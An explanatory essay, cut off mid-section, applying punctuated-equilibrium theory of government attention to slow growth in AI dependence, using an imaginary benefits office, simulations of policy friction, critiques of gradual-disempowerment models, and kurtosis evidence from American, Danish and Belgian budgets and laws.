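# Disproportionate information processing and government reaction to growing AI dependence

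## Slow dependence on AI and the theory of government attention

In political science, disproportionate information processing means responding to information about a problem much less, or much more, than the size of the problem warrants. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built a theory of policy change on this idea in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They argue that policy barely changes for long periods while information about a problem builds up, and then changes suddenly and by a large amount. Government responses to AI dependence could well follow this pattern, because people and organisations can come to rely on AI systems gradually, with no accident or scandal to mark the change.

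### How dependence grows without an event

An imaginary benefits office must decide 2,000 claims a week. It employs 40 clerks, who can each decide 50 claims a week unaided, which is just enough. The office then buys an AI tool that decides the routine 60 per cent of claims, and every clerk uses it from the first day. Nobody loses a job, but three clerks retire each year, and with only 800 claims a week left for the staff, the manager sees no reason to replace them. Each choice is sensible, because decisions go out on time and the wage bill falls. After eight years 16 clerks remain, exactly enough for the 800 claims. If the tool then failed for a week, 1,200 of that week's claims would go undecided.

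| Years after purchase | Clerks | AI adoption | AI delegation | AI dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 28 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 16 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

AI adoption is the share of people, firms or offices that use AI. AI delegation is the share of tasks or decisions that they hand to AI systems. AI dependence is the share of necessary work that nobody could do in time if the AI were withdrawn. In this office, adoption and delegation jump on the day of purchase and then stay constant. After that only dependence changes, so a minister who followed adoption or delegation would conclude that nothing had happened for eight years. It is just as easy to overestimate dependence, because a firm where everyone uses a chatbot to polish emails has full adoption and almost no dependence. Adoption is also much easier to measure than the other two, since researchers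 can ask about it in a survey. To measure dependence, someone has to work out what the office could still do without the tool, or switch the tool off and see.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human influence over economies, states and cultures could erode through many handovers of this kind, without a sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system seeking power. They claim that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. Each handover reduces that need and, in time, also weakens people's ability to steer. Firms without close human oversight outcompete firms that insist on it, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. The unfilled posts in the benefits office fit what they call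 anticipatory disinvestment, in which people who expect a machine to take over a task stop paying to develop the human skill, making the takeover more likely. They fear that humans could permanently lose control over resources and outcomes, which could include extinction.

This is an argument from incentives, and the paper calls for work to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The benefits office example doesn't need that assumption, because dependence rises as the office loses staff, even though the tool never improves. Dependence is therefore narrower than disempowerment and easier to establish. An office can depend heavily on a tool while ministers and voters keep full authority over what the office does.

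Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice growing dependence on AI or act on it, because companies that gain from replacing people would use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion. Research on government attention offers a more ordinary reason, which would hold even if no company lobbied anyone.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The theory of government attention starts from a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", much as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Most of the burden falls on the recipient, since a newspaper takes hours to read as well as money to buy. Simon concluded that a new unit or computer system relieves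 an organisation only if it takes in more information than it passes on. By that rule, another monthly bulletin on the use of AI could leave a ministry worse informed.

Jones and Baumgartner apply the point to government. They find a glut of information in Washington, where an economist might expect it to be scarce and costly. Agencies, think tanks, interest groups and academics supply it, often to officials who never asked for it. The hard task is picking out what matters. In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, a survey of the field, Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic (2018) identify attention as the bottleneck, because without that limit people could monitor their surroundings and respond proportionately to each problem as it arose.

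Scarce attention favours existing policy. Baumgartner (2015), in *Policy Competition and Friction*, suspects that it keeps more ineffective programmes in place than anything else. In a lobbying study he co-wrote, about a fifth of the efforts tracked failed without even provoking opposition, because they never reached the agenda. He also notes that scarce attention can make a small correction that affects few people harder to enact than a reform that affects millions. A loss of three clerks a year is a small problem of this kind.

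### From policy stability to information processing

The theory grew from punctuated equilibrium into a general punctuation thesis and then into a theory of government information processing, the three stages listed in the subtitle of Jones and Baumgartner's *From There to Here*.

The first stage was their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Baumgartner recalls in a recorded talk that the puzzle behind it was why certain policies stayed stable for generations. The book took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1972 had described evolution as long stasis broken by rapid events. In politics, as Beyer and colleagues summarise the book, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups usually runs each policy area. Its members share an understanding of what the policy is for (its "policy image")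 and make only marginal adjustments. Change comes when a neglected side of the issue gets wider attention, outsiders join in, and the dispute moves to a legislature, court or agency that the old circle does not control. Nuclear power in the United States followed this pattern. People saw it as atomic progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental danger and the spread of weapons. The pattern also appears outside the United States. Germany's citizenship law of 1913 lasted nearly 87 years, with small amendments, until parliament replaced it in 1999.

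Attention usually shifts after a disaster, but Beyer and colleagues mention that persistent movement in an indicator, such as a crime rate or a measure of air quality, can also change how people see a policy. This second cause matters a good deal for slow problems.

The second stage dealt with institutions. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) opens with the American old-age pension. After Congress amended the Social Security Act in 1939, two presidents urged expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. A larger scheme would have raised revenue at once, since most payments lay decades ahead. Yet over eleven years Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then in August 1950 President Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending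 on the programme grew 3 per cent in the year before the law, 25 per cent in the year after it and 37 per cent in the year after that.

Their explanation is institutional friction, meaning the costs that rules and the need for agreement impose on turning a signal into policy. They compare it to earthquakes. Tectonic plates press against each other steadily, but friction holds them in place, so the pressure escapes in many tiny tremors and a few very large ones, with fewer moderate quakes than one would expect. Jones and colleagues list the costs of reaching agreement, carrying it out, and searching for information, as well as "cognitive costs", which arise when people do not know that there is a decision to make. The benefits office is an example of this last kind, because nobody has proposed a plan for reserve staff that a committee could block.

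A punctuation is a very large policy change after a period of little change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* likens it to a jump from one stable level of activity to another, higher or lower. To detect such jumps across a whole government, researchers pool thousands of yearly changes and calculate their kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the changes' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. The figure is higher when tiny and huge changes are both unusually common.

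If one budget grows by 0 and 2 points in alternate years for a decade, and another stays flat for nine years and then grows by 10 points in the tenth, both end 10 points higher. But the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second a kurtosis of about 8. Kurtosis does not depend on the order of the years, so a run of huge changes could also produce a high score. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, though they saw little sign of it in their data.

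The third stage, in 2005, combined the limits of human attention and the friction of institutions in one account. A signal is information about a problem that reaches a government. Jones and Baumgartner describe it more loosely as a detectable change in what is happening "out there", and they distinguish the signal from attention to it. Signals are uncertain, because nobody can be sure that anything has changed, and ambiguous, because people can agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. For example, a finance ministry would see a fall from 40 clerks to 28 as efficiency, while an emergency planner would see it as a loss of reserves. Officials give each interpretation a weight, and they may give an unwelcome or unfamiliar one no weight for years.

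A government can handle many issues at once as long as specialists deal with them, but its leaders take up major questions more or less one at a time, so most issues wait. Meanwhile the gap between policy and problem widens, a process called error accumulation, after a 1979 study of budgeting by Larkey. When leaders finally take up an issue, policy has to "catch up" in one go. Jones and Baumgartner reject as incomplete the explanation that governments act once a signal passes a fixed threshold. A signal that prompts action in a quiet year may fail in a crowded one, and its chances also depend on who campaigns for it. The next section gives the theory's equations.

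Two points limit how far the theory applies to AI. First, it explains why governments neglect information they already have, but the benefits office's dependence may not be recorded anywhere. Staff numbers are in one system and the tool's logs in another, so the dependence isn't visible unless somebody combines them. Second, policy can change a great deal without passing through the bottleneck of government attention. Baumgartner cites no-fault divorce, which went from almost unknown to universal in the United States between 1960 and 1980 because a consensus slowly formed among professionals, without a great political battle. Auditors or public managers might come to insist on reserve staff in the same way.

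### Reacting late, in one step, or too much

A government can act late, act in one large step, or do too much. Accounts of government failure often treat these as one complaint, but any of them can be true without the others. Suppose the ministry above the benefits office has decided that the office must be able to work without its tool, and that the office therefore needs three more reserve clerks each year. If the ministry starts in the fourth year and adds three clerks a year, it is late, but it moves smoothly and never overshoots. If it funds all 24 posts on the day of purchase, it takes one large step but is not late. If it does nothing for eight years and then funds 24 posts, it makes a late correction, a large step that only closes the accumulated gap. If instead an outage in the eighth year leads it to ban AI from every benefits office in the country, including those that kept their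 full staff, it does more than close the gap.

Government may also never react to growing dependence on AI. Baumgartner warns against assuming that neglect must end in a correction, the way a financial bubble must burst. For example, he sees no reason to think the imbalance between organised airlines and their unorganised passengers is temporary.

Dates can show that a response came long after the first clear signal, and a series of budgets or laws can show that it came in one step, but neither can show that it was excessive. The Social Security expansion of 1950 was both late and large, yet its growth rates do not show that it was too large. Similarly, a high kurtosis score is evidence of large steps, but the calculation includes no measure of the problem, so it cannot show whether those steps were too large.

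The usual definition of policy overreaction comes from *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, by the political scientist Moshe Maor (2019). An overreaction imposes objective or perceived social costs without producing objective or perceived benefits that offset them. Maor accepts that this makes overreaction a matter of both fact and interpretation. For slow problems, a useful second condition is that the response also exceeds the accumulated gap. Otherwise, a late correction would count as an overreaction merely because its costs turned out to outweigh its benefits.

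Overreaction need not be a mistake either. Jones and Baumgartner cite the invasion of Iraq, based on the claim that the country held weapons of mass destruction, as a case of a government overreacting to a vague signal. Maor's *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019) emphasizes that leaders may overreact on purpose to please voters, or underreact to avoid blame, and that such policies sometimes work. A large and costly response alone is therefore weak evidence that officials misread the information they had.

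Someone also has to decide how much dependence on AI is acceptable before anyone can say that a government did too much about it, and the record of what the government did cannot settle that. Whether 24 reserve clerks are right for the benefits office depends on how long claimants can wait for their money and how likely the tool is to fail. If a month's backlog would do little harm and outages last a day, ten clerks may be enough and 24 too many. If claimants would go hungry within a week, 24 may be too few.

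## The model, and what it predicts when dependence rises steadily

From the late 1950s the standard account of government budgeting was incrementalism, the view that policy makers take last year's policy and adjust it slightly. Its equation is:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Pₜ is this year's policy, Pₜ₋₁ is last year's, and eₜ is the adjustment. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner object that incrementalists never explained how policy makers arrive at the adjustment. If it were the sum of many small, unrelated causes, the yearly changes would form a bell curve with a kurtosis of 3, but real budget changes do not (the next section has the figures). Jones and Baumgartner keep last year's policy as the starting point and add an explanation of how officials turn information into policy changes.

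### Many indicators or one

An official who wanted to respond in proportion would combine all the relevant indicators in one weighted index and change policy by as much as the index implied:

change in policy = k × (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ) + error

Each I is an indicator, and each w is a weight that should reflect how relevant and reliable that indicator is. The constant k converts the index into units of policy, such as pounds or posts. Jones and Baumgartner think people do something like this without writing it down, as when a legislator combines letters, conversations and colleagues' mistakes into a guess about what voters will want.

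Jones and Baumgartner simulated such an index. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators and distorted each set differently, for example by cubing it or taking logarithms, so that no indicator followed a bell curve. When they added the five with equal weights, the kurtosis of the sum was 2.94, almost exactly that of a bell curve. The central limit theorem explains why, since sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve when none of the quantities dominates. Jones and Baumgartner infer that wars, slumps and disasters cannot by themselves explain the high kurtosis of budgets, because a government that weighed all its indicators sensibly would smooth out these shocks.

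Jones and Baumgartner argue that officials usually fix on one indicator and neglect the rest, which is indicator lock. When they gave the cubed indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. The neglected indicators still describe part of the problem, so errors accumulate until officials have to catch up.

This result also depends on the shape of the favoured indicator's distribution. A heavily weighted indicator passes its shape on to the sum, because the others are too light to cancel it. If that indicator already followed a bell curve, the sum would be bell-shaped too. Jones and Baumgartner accept this, though they say an official who chose such an indicator would be lucky. They also say they have no theorem for the general claim, only the simulation.

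Adoption is the obvious candidate for indicator lock in AI, because surveys can measure it easily. Suppose the ministry that oversees the benefits office follows five indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100: adoption, delegation, dependence, outages and complaints. On the day of purchase, adoption goes from 0 to 100 and delegation from 0 to 60. Over the next eight years, only dependence changes, rising from 0 to 60. If the ministry weights the indicators equally, its index rises by 32 points on the first day and by another 12 over the eight years. If it gives adoption a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05, the index rises by 83 points on the first day and by only 3 after that. With the second set of weights, the ministry would be alarmed while the office was still fully staffed and would see little cause for concern as the staff disappeared.

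### Four costs and three response curves

A ministry with a good index still has to act on it, and the four costs from the last section make that harder. Jones and Baumgartner call them decision costs (reaching agreement), transaction costs (carrying it out), information costs (searching for facts) and cognitive costs (not knowing there is a decision to make).

Decision and transaction costs depend heavily on a country's rules. Jones and Baumgartner merge them because reaching agreement is usually the hard part in advanced democracies. The other two costs exist in any organisation. A ministry worried about the benefits office would meet all four roughly in reverse order. Somebody would have to notice that clerks who leave are not being replaced, then pay for a study of how many claims the office could decide without AI, then persuade the finance ministry before recruiting anyone.

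How these costs affect policy depends on how they vary with the strength of the signal. Jones and Baumgartner compare three possibilities, in which R is the response, S the signal, β the strength of the response and C the costs:

- no costs: R = βS
- fixed costs: R = βS − C
- costs that interact with the signal: R = βS × C

With fixed costs, the government ignores weak signals, and above a certain point its response rises in step with the signal. In the third version, resistance holds back the response to a weak signal, but when the signal is strong, people join a bandwagon and push for a larger response than the signal warrants. Nobody knows the exact form of this third response, so Jones and Baumgartner use the cubic R = βS³ as a stand-in. The table gives the three responses when β is 1 and the fixed cost is 0.5.

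| Signal | No costs | Fixed cost | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 |

Jones and Baumgartner represented the two sources of delay by cubing a set of 10,000 signals once for cognitive costs and cubing the results again for institutional costs. Signals from a bell curve had a kurtosis of 36.3 after the first cube and 977 after the second. Signals spread evenly over a range started with a kurtosis of 1.79, which rose to 3.70 and then 9.73.

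The direction of these kurtosis figures matters more than their size. The exact kurtosis is 46.2 for a bell curve cubed once and about 187,000 for one cubed twice. The simulated figures differ because a sample of 10,000 misses most of the rare, enormous values. One entry in the article's table of further runs is 9,999.96, which is almost the highest kurtosis 10,000 numbers can have and occurs when one value is far larger than all the others.

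Jones and Baumgartner also tested the opposite assumption, that people overreact at first and then calm down. They modelled this with a square root, which gave a kurtosis of 2.5, lower than that of a bell curve. Cubing the result to represent institutional friction raised the kurtosis to 7.5. Punctuations can therefore appear even when the public is quick to become alarmed, as long as the legislature is slow to act.

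Fixed costs are enough to raise kurtosis because they eliminate the response to every weak signal. Jones and Baumgartner treat these costs as almost harmless, since the response above the threshold stays in step with the signal. If signals follow a bell curve and the cost equals one standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average), the kurtosis of the responses is about 12. High kurtosis in real budgets is therefore poor evidence that costs shrink as signals grow.

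Using the cube also means assuming that governments overreact to strong signals. In the table, a signal of 2 brings a response of 8. Because this overreaction is an assumption, it cannot also count as a finding.

### The simulation with a threshold

In the curves, a signal that the government ignores one year has no effect the next. Jones and Baumgartner therefore ran a second simulation in which ignored signals build up, using code by the political scientist James Stimson. In each of its million periods, the government receives a random signal from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

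Three settings determine the response. The threshold, C, is now the strength that a signal needs for a full response. The efficiency setting, λ, is the share of a weaker signal that the government answers, so λ = 0 means gridlock. The amplification setting, β, multiplies the response. Whatever the government leaves unanswered carries over to the next signal. If the next signal has the opposite sign, it cancels part of this backlog, which is how the simulation allows a problem to "blow over".

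With C = 3, λ = 0.4 and β = 1, Jones and Baumgartner report a kurtosis of 371 and a chart with the tall peak and fat tails of real budgets. Real budgets are even more extreme, which they attribute to cognitive costs and positive feedback (one change setting off another), both of which the simulation leaves out. A higher threshold gives a higher kurtosis, except when λ is 1, when kurtosis is 3 at every threshold. The government then answers each signal in full as it arrives, so no backlog forms and the responses have the same bell curve as the signals. Jones and Baumgartner conclude that punctuations do not occur without friction.

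The article's equation and prose give different rules, so anyone who reuses the simulation has to choose between them. In the equation, once the backlog and the new signal together exceed C, the government responds only to the new signal. In the prose, the unanswered part is added to the next signal, so a full response also covers the backlog. The calculations below follow the prose, which fits the theory better because a government that never clears its backlog never catches up.

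Neither rule seems to give a kurtosis of 371 with these settings. Under the printed equation, kurtosis could not go above about 117. Under the rule in the prose, a kurtosis of 371 would require large responses to come less often than about once in 300 periods. But a backlog of random signals of this size should pass a threshold of 3 every 20 or 30 periods, which would give a kurtosis in the teens. The code may have used a third rule. The general finding that friction raises kurtosis still holds, but the exact values deserve little weight.

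### A signal that does not cancel out

In the published simulation, signals average zero, so pressure for more of a policy and pressure for less of it tend to cancel out over time. Growing dependence on AI builds in one direction, because each clerk the benefits office loses adds to the earlier losses unless the office rehires. The five cases below are this report's own extension of Jones and Baumgartner's model to a signal of this kind.

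In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner discuss a physical parallel, the sandpile of the physicist Per Bak. Bak dropped sand onto a plate one grain at a time and counted the grains that fell off. Usually none did, but occasionally a single grain set off a landslide. Bak kept the input constant, but the output still came in bursts.

Suppose a government receives a signal of 0.3 every quarter, C is 3, and β is 1 unless the table gives another value. When the backlog and the new signal together exceed C, the government responds to all of it and the backlog returns to zero. Otherwise, it responds to a share λ of the new signal and adds the rest to the backlog. With no friction, it would respond with 0.3 each quarter.

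| Case | Settings | Before the large response | Large response | Gap it has to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Gridlock | λ = 0 | Nothing for 10 quarters | 3.3 in quarter 11 | 3.3 |
| (b) Partial response | λ = 0.4 | 0.12 a quarter for 16 quarters | 3.18 in quarter 17 | 3.18 |
| (c) Amplification | λ = 0, β = 1.5 | Nothing for 10 quarters | 4.95 in quarter 11 | 3.3 |
| (d) Rising threshold | λ = 0, C rises by 0.1 a quarter | Nothing for 15 quarters | 4.8 in quarter 16 | 4.8 |
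| (e) Forgetting | λ = 0, 15% of the backlog forgotten each quarter | Nothing | Never | Grows without limit |

The numbers are arbitrary and don't forecast dates, but the benefits office illustrates them. It loses three clerks a year, or three-quarters of a clerk each quarter. If that quarterly loss is the signal of 0.3, one unit is 2.5 clerks and the threshold is 7.5 clerks.

In case (a), the ministry does nothing for two and a half years and then funds the equivalent of 8.25 posts at once. Jones and Baumgartner describe the burst of action after a long delay as an "overresponse". It is one relative to that quarter's signal, since the response of 3.3 is eleven times the signal of 0.3. But it exactly replaces the 8.25 clerks' worth of capacity the office has lost by then, so it is a late correction. The harm is that for two and a half years the office would have been short of staff in an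 outage.

In case (b), partial response delays the large step from quarter 11 to quarter 17 but hardly shrinks it. The ministry would seem responsive throughout, because it would be funding a few hours of extra staff time every quarter. A ministry that responded to 90 per cent of each signal would not take its large step for 23 years, by which time hardly any of its staff would remember small steps seeming inadequate, and the step would still be just over 3.

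Partial response also changes the kurtosis of the recorded responses. In the published simulation, kurtosis falls to 3 as λ approaches 1, but with a steady signal it rises. If the cycle in case (a) repeats, kurtosis is about 9. If the cycle in case (b) repeats, it is about 15, because the large steps come less often. A government that deals with most of a slow problem as it arises could therefore have a more punctuated record than one that ignores the problem completely.

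The government does more than close the gap only in case (c), where the ministry funds about 12 posts to replace 8.25. Whether this counts as an overreaction in the full sense depends on whether the extra posts are worth their cost. When β is 1 or less, the government in this model can't overshoot, however long it waits, because it never responds to more than the signals it has received. Cases (a) and (c) have the same kurtosis because multiplying every response by 1.5 leaves it unchanged.

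Jones and Baumgartner discuss a likely source of amplification in their book. In a cascade, people watch each other instead of the problem, so each person's reaction prompts more reactions. Diners choose a restaurant because it is hard to get into, and investors buy because others are buying. In early 2002, after a run of corporate scandals, members of Congress became concerned about corporate governance all at once, and no financial regulator could then have proposed looser rules. If a minister banned an AI tool after an outage in one benefits office, ministers elsewhere might ban similar tools because their colleague had just done so. The simulation does not model cascades and instead uses a fixed multiplier that the user chooses. It shows that overreaction needs amplification, but it cannot predict when amplification will occur.

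The threshold may also move. John Padgett's model of budgeting, which Jones and Baumgartner discuss, gives one reason. A proposal has to succeed on its merits and suit the political climate, so its chance of passing is the product of the two probabilities. A plan for reserve clerks with a 90 per cent chance on its merits has no chance in a year when the climate rules out new spending. When the climate improves, many delayed proposals can pass together.

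Dependence could raise the threshold, because a finance ministry gets used to a smaller wage bill and the people who could train new clerks retire. In case (d) the threshold rises from 3.1 in the first quarter to 4.6 in the sixteenth, when the backlog passes it. The correction is later and larger than in case (a), but it still only closes the gap. If the threshold rose by 0.2 a quarter, the response would come in quarter 31 and amount to 9.3. If it rose by 0.3 a quarter, as fast as the backlog, the response would never come.

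Case (e) also leads to permanent inaction, this time because the government gradually forgets what it has left undone as officials change jobs and reports go out of date. It forgets 15 per cent of the backlog each quarter, or about half in a year. The pressure levels off at 2, where the government forgets 0.3 each quarter, as much as it learns. The ministry would always feel as though the benefits office were about five clerks short, even though the actual shortage would reach 24 after eight years.

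With these settings, forgetting 10 per cent or more a quarter permanently prevents a large response. If the government answers 40 per cent of each signal, as in case (b), forgetting 6.25 per cent a quarter is enough, because less of each signal reaches the backlog.

Real signals would also be noisy. If random variation of the size used in the published simulation were added to the steady 0.3, then over ten quarters the trend would add 3.0 to the backlog, while the noise would typically add or remove about 3.2. The noise could therefore make the response come earlier or later during the first few years. After a hundred quarters, the trend would have added 30 and the noise would have added or removed about 10, so noise alone could no longer mask the trend.

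In the model, friction alone makes governments respond to AI dependence late and in large steps. They overreact only if something also amplifies the response. A government that forgets fast enough, or whose threshold rises fast enough, may never make the large correction. These outcomes call for different remedies. A lower threshold would help in case (a). In case (c), it would make the response earlier and smaller, but the government would still do 50% more than the gap required. In case (e), a lasting record of the backlog might help more than a lower threshold. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to gradual change, which affects how much they forget.

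### When reacting to crises wears down capacity

In all five cases, the government can respond at least as well after a large response as before it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that reacting to crises can itself weaken the ability to act. Sahoo considers a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, in which AI systems decide what gets attention and money. Because these systems favour whatever is most striking, institutions keep chasing visible crises. Analysts who could have studied slow problems move to emergency work or leave. The weakened institution hands more decisions to AI, which weakens it further. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, a crisis often ends a period of neglect, while in Sahoo's it makes the next one worse.

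Sahoo measures capacity as an institution's ability to challenge and change what an AI system recommends. It develops from year to year as follows:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if the capacity went unused)

Delegation, measured from 0 to 1, rises when striking events get more attention and when capacity falls. Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as public registers for challenging AI decisions, postpone this to 25 to 35 years. It takes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of decay and 8 to 12 years with faster ones. Sahoo concludes that these safeguards delay the outcome but don't change it, and that institutions need to protect budgets for prevention and reserve some decisions for people.

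Much of this follows from the equation, which has no term for hiring, training or practice, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. With full delegation and disuse, an institution loses 17 per cent of its capacity a year, half of it in under four years and 94 per cent in fifteen. Any rates would produce a point of no return, because a quantity that keeps shrinking towards zero must eventually pass any level above zero. Sahoo nevertheless presents the existence of such a point under all three sets of rates as a robust finding. Sahoo also gives no value for the critical level and no formula for delegation, so nobody can check the figure of 15 to 20 years.

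The evidence for the decay rates is weak. Sahoo cites experiments in which people's ability to correct an AI system fell by 10 to 15 per cent a month, and takes them to suggest an annual rate of 10 to 15 per cent. But a loss of 10 per cent a month compounds to 72 per cent a year. One of the papers Sahoo cites for the decay of unused skills is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

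A case study of the American federal budget has a similar problem. According to Sahoo, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages imply a total budget of less than $180 billion in both years, but the actual budget was in the trillions. Sahoo acknowledges that the decay rates are uncertain and that one country's budget is limited evidence, so the timelines are best read as illustrations.

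The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits easily into Jones and Baumgartner's model. Suppose that in case (a) every large response uses up staff and goodwill, raising the threshold by 0.6. Each response then takes longer to come and is larger than the one before. The first comes after 11 quarters and amounts to 3.3, the second comes 13 quarters later and amounts to 3.9, and the third comes 15 quarters after that and amounts to 4.5. None overshoots, and the government keeps acting, so even this version does not lead to Sahoo's permanent collapse.

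Crises have the opposite effect in a model that lets people relearn. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) track human skill on a scale from 0 to 1. In their model, people learn faster when they already have some skill and still do some of the work themselves, and they forget faster as they delegate more. In simulations with an AI about 90 per cent as capable as a human expert, average skill settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. In a version where the AI failed 5 per cent of the time, making people do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

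Park and colleagues fitted their rates of forgetting to studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS, using one observation per group. Their model also predicts that skill collapses suddenly once AI passes a critical level of capability, but they call this a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports only the rates of forgetting. Their result on failures is easier to believe, since it mostly requires that practice preserves skill.

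The two models differ on the effects of a crisis because they describe different kinds of crisis. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the AI stops and people have to do its work, so they get practice. In Sahoo's account, an emergency takes people away from preparing for slow problems. One outage at the benefits office could have both effects. The clerks would spend a week deciding routine claims by hand, while the ministry's planners dropped their study of reserve staff to deal with angry claimants. The practice would help the 16 remaining clerks but would not replace the 24 who had gone.

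## What records of budgets, laws and hearings show

If friction causes punctuations, the institutions where agreement is hardest to reach should have the most punctuated records. Researchers can test this without knowing how serious any particular problem was. They rank institutions by how hard it is to act in them, then compare the kurtosis of their outputs.

### American budgets, laws and hearings

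Jones and colleagues made this comparison in 2003, using 15 American data sets with 305,486 observations. They sorted news stories, hearings and laws into 19 broad topics and calculated how much each topic's share changed from year to year. For budgets they used yearly percentage changes in spending. An editor can move a newspaper to a new topic overnight, while a congressional hearing takes some planning and the support of a committee's majority. A law needs both houses of Congress and the president, and a budget needs all of that as well as changes to settled routines. The study also included elections and the stock market as low-friction comparisons, because voters and traders can act without anyone else's consent.

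| Group | Kurtosis of each series | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Markets, elections and news | House elections 3.67, Senate elections 4.52, presidential elections 5.85, Dow Jones index 7.63, *New York Times* stories 10.18 | 6.37 |
| Policy processes | Executive orders 9.75, specialist reporting on Congress 23.54, laws 23.81, Senate hearings 28.42, House hearings 29.28 | 22.84 |
| Budgets | Total federal spending 59.55, spending authority by programme 85.29 | 72.42 |

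The five policy scores actually average 22.96. Every series scores above 3, the score of a bell curve, and the group averages rise as the theory predicts. The order within the groups fits the theory less well. Laws score below hearings, although passing a law takes far more agreement. Executive orders score about the same as newspaper coverage, and the stock market, which has the least friction, scores higher than any election.

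The gap between laws and hearings could be due to chance. The 17,041 laws in the data yield only 950 yearly changes by topic, and the published margins of error use a formula that holds only for samples from a bell curve. These series have heavy tails, so the true margins are wider. More than a third of the 305,486 total observations are county results in presidential elections, so the total is less impressive than its size suggests.

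In a second test, Jones and colleagues fitted curves to the tails of each series. A double exponential curve fitted every series best except budgets, which followed a power law, a curve with even heavier tails. Among the policy series, laws had the shallowest slope and so the longest tail, which restored them to the position the theory predicts. But the slope measures how large the changes typically are, and a symmetrical double exponential has a kurtosis of 6 whatever its slope. Laws may have large percentage changes because there are few of them, and chance produces larger percentage changes in small counts. Congress passed about 18 laws per topic each year, while the House held about 42 hearings per topic.

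Increases in activity came in larger bursts than decreases. Jones and colleagues infer from this that governments rush into new areas but withdraw cautiously from old ones.

### The same test in Denmark and Belgium

The American constitution was designed to make legislation difficult, so the pattern might be peculiar to the United States. To test this, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They calculated both ordinary kurtosis and L-kurtosis, which is much less sensitive to a single extreme value. L-kurtosis is about 0.123 for a bell curve and cannot exceed 1. All three countries had punctuated records, and the countries resembled each other more than the stages of policy-making within each country did. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that punctuation increases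 from inputs (such as elections and news) to policy processes to budgets. The table shows averages of their L-kurtosis scores.

| Country | Inputs | Policy processes | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

(The Danish average treats a printed score of 0.025 for radio news as a misprint for 0.25.)

Budgets are unusually punctuated in every country. The rise in punctuation from inputs to policy processes is small in Denmark and Belgium, where the Belgian scores come from only about ten yearly changes per topic. It disappears in the United States, where laws and presidential elections both score 0.25. The evidence that budgets are unusually punctuated is therefore much stronger than the evidence that punctuation rises steadily with friction. Budgets also differ from the other series in ways other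 than friction. The American budget data cover 62 programmes, some of them small, and a small programme can double more easily than the broad topics used for laws.

New governments account for few of the large steps. John and Jennings, cited by Baumgartner and colleagues, studied the speeches in which British governments announce their plans for the year. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in a new government's first year. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) classed the most extreme 10 per cent of yearly changes in the American budget as punctuations. These made up 10.1 per cent of changes in presidents' first budgets and 10.0 per cent in later ones.

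### Friction, imitation and missing information

High kurtosis could also come from imitation, with politicians taking up an issue because their rivals have. This matters for AI dependence because, in the model, friction alone produces only late corrections, while a cascade of imitation could make governments overreact.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, tried to separate friction from imitation in Belgium. They used 10,555 questions that 12 parties asked in parliament during the 1990s and 180,265 items from nine newspapers and television channels, sorted into 25 issues. They predicted the weekly change in each party's attention to each issue in two ways. They used the party's own recent changes and the time since its last big jump to capture friction, and recent changes in other parties' attention to capture imitation. They did the same for the news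 media, day by day, then measured the L-kurtosis of the changes their predictions didn't explain.

| | Original | Friction removed | Imitation removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 0.757 | 0.450 | 0.636 | 0.446 |
| News media | 0.606 | 0.463 | 0.559 | 0.443 |

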